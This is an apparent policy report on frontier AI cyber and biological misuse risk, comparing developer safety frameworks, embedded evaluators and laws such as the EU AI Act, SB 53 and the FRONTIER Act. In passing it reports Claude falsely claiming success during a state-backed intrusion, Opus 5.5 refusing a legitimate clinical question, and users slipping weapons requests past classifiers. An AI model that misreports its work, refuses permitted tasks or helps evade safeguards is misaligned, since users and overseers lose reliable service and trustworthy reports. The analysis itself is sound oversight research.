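The time defenders have depends on how soon attackers can download a model with similar skills. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind comparable closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The open-weight models also cost less to run. One full attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far.

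If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have matched it between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its result does not predict this, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. Kimi K3 had not caught up in July. On a test of 41 known browser flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the flaws. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

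Different people have to check and report a flaw, write the repair and install it in that time. Suppose that checking and reporting takes a month and writing the repair takes two weeks. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to install half of the available repairs for flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. Half of the affected systems would then be repaired after about 99 days, which just fits within the shortest lag of four months. But Verizon also found that about 8% of these flaws, the most urgent to repair, were still open after a year.

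Much shorter delays in installing updates have left hospitals open to attack. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had released a fix for 59 days earlier. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England and led to thousands of cancelled appointments. Hospitals may delay an update because they can't take a scanner out of use, or because the manufacturer must first confirm that the scanner will still work safely.

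Utilities have similar difficulties with equipment that runs around the clock. Reliability rules for the larger parts of the North American power grid give operators 35 days to assess a new security patch, then another 35 to install it or write a plan for managing the risk. Such a plan can postpone installation for much longer. Installing the patch within 70 days would fit within AISI's interval, but waiting for a yearly maintenance shutdown would not.

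Publishing a repair can make things worse for anyone who is slow to install it, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Models are becoming good at exploiting known flaws. Astra scored 100% on a public test of this skill, although OpenAI built a newer test because it worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training. A programme that finds thousands of flaws could therefore protect a bank that updates within days while exposing a small hospital that takes a year. There is little sign of this yet. VulnCheck knows of attackers exploiting two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it attributes to Anthropic.

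When the lead runs out, the people most exposed will be those who rely on hospitals, water companies and local governments with old equipment and few security staff. These organisations cannot count on repairs arriving in time, so they need protection that works on unrepaired systems. AISI and Anthropic both recommend strict access controls and thorough logging. A hospital can also keep vulnerable machines on a separate network, store backups offline and practise working on paper. These measures require money and staff time, but not an advanced model.

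### When a cyberattack would be catastrophic

A cyberattack can pass the billion-dollar damage threshold in state laws without any help from AI. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malicious software hidden in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread to companies around the world, and a White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion. Cyberattacks that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people are much harder to find. Attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, but operators restored it within hours, partly by working the switches by hand. After a 2024 attack on a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals, one hospital trust concluded that a delayed result had contributed to a patient's death.

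Most computer failures end before they kill many people, because staff switch to manual methods and engineers restore the system. An attack would be more likely to cause mass casualties if it lasted for weeks, damaged equipment that takes months to replace, or struck many places at once so they could not help one another. AI makes simultaneous attacks more plausible, because one group could run many intrusions at the same time. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of its new Glasswing partners could affect more than 100 million people. Since "affect" can mean anything from inconvenience to death, the figure indicates how far a failure might spread but not how much harm it would do.

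The best-known case of an AI-run attack fell well short of catastrophe. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the model had done 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions.

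The campaign shows that a hosted model can do most of the labour of a real intrusion despite its developer's safeguards. If the estimate of the model's share is right and its work takes no staff time, the same number of people could run five to ten times as many campaigns. Monitoring was also useful, because Anthropic noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned victims.

Anthropic's disclosure does not show how much Claude added to the group's abilities. A state already employs skilled hackers, who might have broken into the same organisations without Claude, and nobody has compared the results with and without it. Claude's output also included false reports of success, so people needed to check it. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for them to verify the account. The group's purpose was to steal information, and nothing in the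 disclosure suggests that it tried to damage equipment or hurt anyone.

The models of 2026 are much more capable than the one in that campaign. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Google has confirmed the first case of real attackers using an AI-developed exploit for a previously unknown flaw. This is further evidence that attackers use AI's cyber abilities, though it does not make mass casualties much more likely.

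### Large firms and everyone else

Critics say restricted release favours large firms and the governments of the United States and its allies. The first named Glasswing partners were mostly American technology companies that could already afford excellent security teams. Anthropic speaks of expanding the programme with "US and allied governments", and individuals cannot apply for Daybreak Red. An independent researcher or a hospital outside those alliances has to rely on weaker tools for defence. Even an approved foreign user can lose access for political reasons. In 2026 the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The companies that decide who gets access also sell security products, so they profit from keeping access scarce.

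Supporters reply that the first partners make software that everyone else uses. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, a clinic in Lagos gets the same update as a bank in New York, and neither needs access to the model. Releasing the model to everyone would also give it to attackers, who can exploit a flaw at once while the clinic waits for a repair. Access has also widened. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes how the company lets approved security companies build its models into their own products and services, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reports partnerships with 16 major vendors. A small organisation can benefit through a supplier if it can pay for one.

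The reply is convincing for widely used software, but it does not cover faults that exist in only one system. When AISI spent two weeks using leading models to examine a test copy of its own research platform, it found and repaired several configuration mistakes. No update from Microsoft or Mozilla would have corrected them. Every hospital and water company has mistakes of this kind, as well as old or custom-made programs that no Glasswing partner maintains. Somebody has to examine each of these systems with a capable model and then repair the faults. Large firms can pay for this themselves, but most small public services will need a government or charity to fund it.

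## What developers have committed themselves to

Anthropic voluntarily kept its strongest cyber model from the public in April 2026. Developers make most such decisions under rules they write themselves. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and some laws now require them.

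### How a framework works

A framework starts with a danger specific enough to test for, such as a novice using a chatbot to make a known biological weapon. The company sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards, and tests new models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards, checks how well they work and decides whether to release the model.

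*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the core of a good framework as a set of if-then rules that each pair a measure of danger with a measure of protection. A company could decide, for example, that if a model beats the average virologist on a troubleshooting test, it will not release the model until the model's classifiers withstand 1,000 hours of expert attack. Writing the rule early commits the company before it knows what a delay would cost.

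The tests are hard to specify in advance. Anthropic explains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Test results can also be inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that this decision took assessments "more subjective than we would like". The same problem arises in biology, because a laboratory trial takes longer than the gap between model releases.

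A company that writes its own rules can also change them. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for evaluations every three months. The company finished one round three days late, reported the lapse itself, and extended the interval to six months in the next version to avoid rushed testing. The delay did little harm and the reason for the longer interval was sensible, but no outsider had to agree to the change.

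### Five frameworks compared

Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so any comparison soon goes out of date. The table compares the July version with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025). OpenAI has since announced a rewrite, and the other three may also have revised their terms.

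| Developer | Threshold for misuse | Required safeguard | Who decides | If safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons; replacing scarce experts in making novel ones; none for cyber | Classifiers, vetting of exempt users, attack testing, security controls; wider coverage for novel weapons | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No general promise to pause; delay in some competitive situations |
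| OpenAI | High: enabling novices to make known biological or chemical threats, or removing bottlenecks to large cyber operations. Critical: enabling experts to make novel threats, or attacking many hardened systems unaided | High: before release. Critical: during development too | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | High: no release. Critical: no further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
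| Google DeepMind | Enough help with weapons or high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | A written case for safety; security for the weights | Internal governance councils | General release waits until a council accepts the case |
| Meta | High: significant help towards a listed biological, chemical or cyber attack. Critical: uniquely enabling one | Measures that reduce the risk to moderate | Senior leaders | High: no release. Critical: development stops |
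| xAI | Answering 1 in 20 or more restricted questions | Refusals and filters | Staff assigned to each risk | May suspend accounts or shut the system down in an emergency |

Anthropic and OpenAI describe nearly the same danger in biology, a person with basic technical training who gets enough help to make a known weapon. Both also use a baseline with a fixed date, which for OpenAI is the tools available in 2021 and for Anthropic's novel weapons threshold is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date keeps each release from raising the baseline for the next. Under Meta's Critical threshold the baseline can rise, because a model cannot "uniquely" enable an attack that another available model already makes possible.

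xAI's threshold concerns behaviour instead of ability. It is easy to check, unlike most of the others, but a model that knows how to make a weapon passes if it refuses often enough. Suppose that a model answers 4% of restricted questions, which is within the limit. If each rewording of a question had an independent 4% chance of an answer, an attacker who tried 20 wordings would have a 56% chance of getting one.

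The frameworks differ most on cyberattack. Anthropic's list of thresholds does not include it, although the company restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. A developer can do more than its framework requires, but outsiders cannot use Anthropic's framework to predict when the company will restrict another model for this reason, or to object if it doesn't.

People inside the company make the decision under all five frameworks. Anthropic gives a limited role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. The trust and the board must both approve a risk assessment if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and inform the board and the trust afterwards.

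### Claude Opus 5.5 and the threshold for novel weapons

In September 2026 Anthropic treated its new model Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel ones. Under CB-1 the company must maintain classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, vet the users it exempts from them, pay bounties for jailbreaks and protect the weights from theft. In the informal blog test, Opus 5.5 refused a legitimate question about clinical samples, probably as a side effect of these safeguards.

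CB-2 would have committed Anthropic to protections at least as strong over a wider range of uses. If Anthropic found that a model had crossed CB-2, it would have to cover the most likely routes to novel weapons as well as known weapons. The wider range matters because the venom and toxin projects got past a classifier aimed only at known weapons.

Anthropic's advice to the industry is stricter than its plan for itself. It thinks that at CB-2, developers would probably need security roughly equal to RAND's SL4, a standard meant to defeat most routine operations by the most capable state hackers, but it does not unconditionally promise to meet that standard itself.

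Anthropic rewrote its CB-2 threshold in May, four months before it released Opus 5.5. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), from February, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to make weapons far more damaging than Covid-19. To cross it now, a model must be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists (Anthropic suggests hundreds) through the whole process, from designing a weapon to releasing it. The team it helps may have millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from leading programmes, and the harm only has to be comparable to that of Covid-19.

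One of these changes makes the threshold harder to cross, and the other makes it easier. A model that speeds up an expert team without replacing its scarcest member could have crossed the February threshold, if the weapon was destructive enough, but would not cross the present one. A model that replaced that specialist for a weapon about as harmful as Covid-19 would cross only the present threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic calls the change a clarification. That is hard to accept when some models would cross one version but not the other. An outsider cannot easily tell whether Opus 5.5 is one of them.

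### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

In September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach Critical, its highest level, in cybersecurity. Under its April 2025 framework, a model reaches that level if, given tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. The outside evidence on Astra was mixed, since Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, so OpenAI seems to have chosen the higher rating out of caution, despite some doubt.

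The 2025 text required OpenAI to specify safeguards fit for a Critical model or stop developing it. OpenAI chose safeguards and released Astra, reserving its advanced cyber abilities for vetted defenders. The Critical rating therefore restricted who could use those abilities but did not prevent the model's release.

OpenAI also judged for itself that the safeguards were good enough. Outsiders can test a model's ability fairly directly by giving it difficult targets. Checking whether safeguards will hold is harder, because that also depends on how skilled and persistent future attackers are.

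In November, shortly before its planned stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of its policy. The source is Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. Techkoll reports the announcement alongside criticism of Anthropic's progress towards AI that can build itself, so the decision may concern automated research rather than weapons.

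### Relaxing when rivals do less

Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a threshold only once the required safeguards were in place. A footnote said Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped the promise in February 2026.

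Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. Society's risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

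An example shows when this argument works. Suppose 40 of 100 would-be attackers use a careful company's model, whose safeguards stop 90% of them, and the other 60 use rival models, which stop half. A total of 34 get dangerous help. If the careful company withdrew its model and all 40 switched to rivals, 50 would get help. Withdrawal would reduce the total only if fewer than eight of the 40 switched.

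The argument is much weaker if the careful company is ahead. A pause usually holds back a new model and leaves the old one in service, so attackers cannot get the new abilities anywhere until a rival catches up. Anthropic's policy partly reflects this. Anthropic promises to delay if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

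However, "highly capable" in version 3.4 refers to automating AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. A model could therefore be far ahead of every rival in biology without triggering the promise to delay.

Version 3.0 covers two other competitive situations. If all competitors with highly capable models can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection, and delay its own models until it does. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay. Both clauses depend on competitors improving their safeguards, so they do nothing about a competitor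 that refuses to.

Critics see the rewrite as a retreat. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, objects, among other complaints about the company, that Anthropic has abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei replies with a list of costly choices, including strict biology filters, the delay of Mythos and support for SB 53. Mowshowitz discusses the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic added in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and the July version says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

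The choices on Amodei's list are evidence of good intentions, but they do not answer the complaint. Any company can choose to pause. The old pledge was valuable because, despite its exception, it limited Anthropic's freedom to continue when pausing would be expensive, and because outsiders could cite it if Anthropic did not pause. But a pledge that the company would have dropped at the first serious test was worth less than it appeared, and Anthropic at least announced the change before such a test came.

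In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. One goal was to build an internal method that found jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with recent bounty results. The work is useful and had a public deadline, but Anthropic calls the goals "not hard commitments" and assessed its own success.

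Other developers also have clauses about competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It undertakes first to confirm that the risk has really changed, to announce the adjustment and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind noted that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. If one company relaxes its safeguards because of a careless rival, a third can cite both as grounds for relaxing its own.

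### Scores from outside

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from lacking measures that at least one competitor had already adopted.

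| Area | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unfamiliar dangers, because they test mainly for categories they have already named. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Companies often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" instead of measurable terms, and phrases such as "may consider" left them free to decide later whether to pause. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

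The scores measure the companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a vague policy scores badly, and a careless one could score well by copying good wording. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic's 34% predates the February 2026 rewrite of its policy, so it applies to a version that still contained the pledge to pause.

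### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that developers admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The idea addresses a weakness in outside testing, which has usually happened shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that many risks depend on the procedures around a model as much as on the model. In the case of misuse, for example, outsiders attacking Anthropic's classifiers could not have discovered that 133 million contractor chats ran without them, but someone with access to internal records might have.

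Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and already ran a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

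The arrangement with METR, a non-profit, is more independent. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes the terms. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot block METR's publications, but it may ask METR to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR may then say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

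METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. SecureBio is in the lowest, where it carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of a weak biological safeguard could help an attacker. But under these terms Anthropic could also withhold a finding that was merely embarrassing.

OpenAI announced its embedded assessment programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo has six people inside the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. The assessors can see some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as unreleased models,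 source code and training data. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Critics doubt that this is the access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Even Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI approved in advance. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

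Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain publicly how such limits affect its conclusions, which should reveal any serious obstruction. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the September promise remains unmet. He is right on the published terms, although the pilots may lead to something closer to what was promised.

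For preventing misuse, what the assessments cover matters as much as the access. Apollo is investigating whether models covertly work against their developers, Transluce is reviewing tests for behaviour such as deception, and METR is looking at misaligned behaviour and the systems that monitor it. These priorities are sensible after the attack on Hugging Face, but none of the four pilots concentrates on whether a person could use an OpenAI model to make a weapon.

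### Beyond a developer's control

Even a strict framework with independent evaluators binds only the company that adopts it. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 days after government testers had published their concerns about its safeguards, and no promise by Anthropic or OpenAI could have prevented that. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, goes further and calls for legislation on testing, auditing and embedded evaluators.

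A developer also has no authority over the materials an attacker needs. Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis could sign a letter in favour of compulsory DNA screening, but they cannot make a supplier check an order. A developer cannot prepare a health service for an outbreak either. Anthropic's framework comes closest of the five, with a plan for novel weapons under which the company would identify the most worrying threats and recommend to policymakers how to detect and respond to them early. Governments would still have to pay for the laboratories, respirators and hospital staff.

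## What laws and regulators require

Developers cannot release themselves from legal duties as they can from voluntary promises. Four laws deal directly with catastrophic risk from the most capable models. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are already in force, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All four mainly require large developers to write down how they manage the risk, follow that plan and report serious incidents. Only the European law expressly lets a regulator order a model off the market.

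### The European Union

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The European Commission can also designate models below that level. Developers must test these models, including with simulated attacks, and must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. Releasing the weights under an open licence does not exempt a developer from these duties.

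A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. It requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, and normally have to bring in outside evaluators. Deadlines for reporting an incident range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

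Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that refuses still has the same duties under the Act, but must find another way to show that it meets them.

The duties have applied since August 2025, though models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties only since 2 August 2026, which is too recent to judge how firmly it will use its powers. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger. An order to withdraw a hosted model would cut off European users at once, but an order against an open-weight model could only stop the developer from distributing more copies in Europe.

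### Three American states

The three state laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and place most duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's SB 53 requires these large developers to publish a safety framework and review it every year, publish a report with each new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, usually every three months (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The office also receives incident reports. In early 2026 it had not yet released its official reporting system and was taking reports through contact details on its website, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

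| Law | Deadline for incident reports | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2 to 15 days for most serious incidents, under the code | AI Office, and usually outside evaluators under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger |
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No compulsory audit | $1 million per violation |
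| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | State office, but no compulsory audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 counts as large, and far less for the leading developers. Only California's Attorney General can seek it. A developer that breaks its own framework also breaks the law, which gives its published promises more force than before. But a developer may change its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days, and the reasons don't need anyone's approval. Anthropic could therefore still rewrite its threshold for novel weapons, as it did in May 2026.

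SB 53 requires incident reports mostly after somebody has been hurt. Theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Nothing known about the five biology projects that Anthropic described in September meets this definition, although the users evaded the company's controls. The contractor chats that ran without biological classifiers do not seem to meet it either, and the classifiers were still missing for about three months after the law took effect.

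An employee might still reveal a gap of this kind. SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and lets them sue. But the law mainly covers people whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents. A contractor, or an engineer on another team who noticed that a classifier was off, might not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrower eligibility to late amendments.

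New York's law is much the same as California's, but it gives developers less time to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and large developers must register with that office.

Illinois goes furthest of the three states. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) classes the bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan. Incident reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). From January 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says California and New York do not require.

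Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. But the auditor's job is to check compliance, and a developer can comply fully with a weak framework. xAI's 2025 framework let a model answer almost 5% of restricted questions, so an auditor who measured 4% would have to report that the company had met its own standard. The audit would be more useful for checking whether a company's classifiers were running on all the traffic they were supposed to cover.

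California followed in September 2026, when its governor signed one law setting up a framework for independent AI audits and another creating a register of auditors, with standards for their independence (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). These laws may also help Illinois, whose audits will depend on finding auditors who understand the technology and do no other business with the company they audit.

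### Britain and China

Britain has no law aimed at the most capable models. Its AI Security Institute tests many of them before release, but it relies on developers for access and cannot block a launch. Criminal law punishes people who develop biological or chemical weapons or break into computers, whether or not they use AI.

China regulates AI services that companies offer to the public within the country. Providers of chatbots that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, who can suspend a service that breaks the rules. Most of the required tests concern forbidden content, such as political subversion or discrimination. A 2025 Chinese government framework lists loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as a risk of AI, but it is non-binding guidance. The main rules exclude developers that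 don't offer a service to the public in China, so they do little about a model whose weights people download abroad.

### Voluntary rules in Washington

No U.S. federal law requires developers to test their models for catastrophic misuse. Around the beginning of June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, Allison Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes the program as a framework for cybersecurity evaluations. Cyber ability is easier to measure than biological uplift, so it is a sensible place to begin. But because the reviews are voluntary, developers can decline them, and those that most need a review are the most likely to do so.

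On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the Accord in court, but it could make a broken promise more embarrassing. It also extends the idea of an outside auditor to companies that had not committed to one.

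In December 2025 the Trump administration issued an executive order discouraging state regulation of AI in favour of a uniform national policy. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, called it "outrageous" to block the states while doing nothing at the federal level (Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026)). A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so SB 53 remains in force unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down.

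### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). It defines catastrophic risk almost exactly as SB 53 does but would require more of developers.

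Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer counts as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A well-funded start-up with few customers would have to publish a framework, which SB 53 does not require of it. Large developers would also need a yearly audit of whether they follow their frameworks. Very large developers are those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards are good enough, which would address the main weakness of the Illinois audit.

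The bill's standard for "good enough" is looser than it sounds. A model passes if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A model expected to bring $100 billion in benefits would pass even with a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe, because the expected loss is $50 billion. Few people would accept this reasoning for a nuclear reactor. The benefits would also go largely to the company and its customers, while everyone else shared the risk. And the verifiers would have to assign numbers to probabilities that nobody has been able to estimate.

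If a verifier found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding each time. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

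Orders would also normally cover modified versions of a model and new models trained largely on its outputs. This could hinder distillation by American companies. An order would have much less effect on someone who had already downloaded the weights, because it binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly work with them.

### Anthropic's draft and other proposals

Anthropic has privately shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that covered developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Registered outside evaluators would review them regularly. The draft builds on an earlier Anthropic framework, which would cover only developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500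 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

The draft makes it hard for the government to stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm above SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. According to Baker Botts's summary, the risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. A model that could help somebody repeat Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack would apparently not qualify, because sarin is a chemical weapon.

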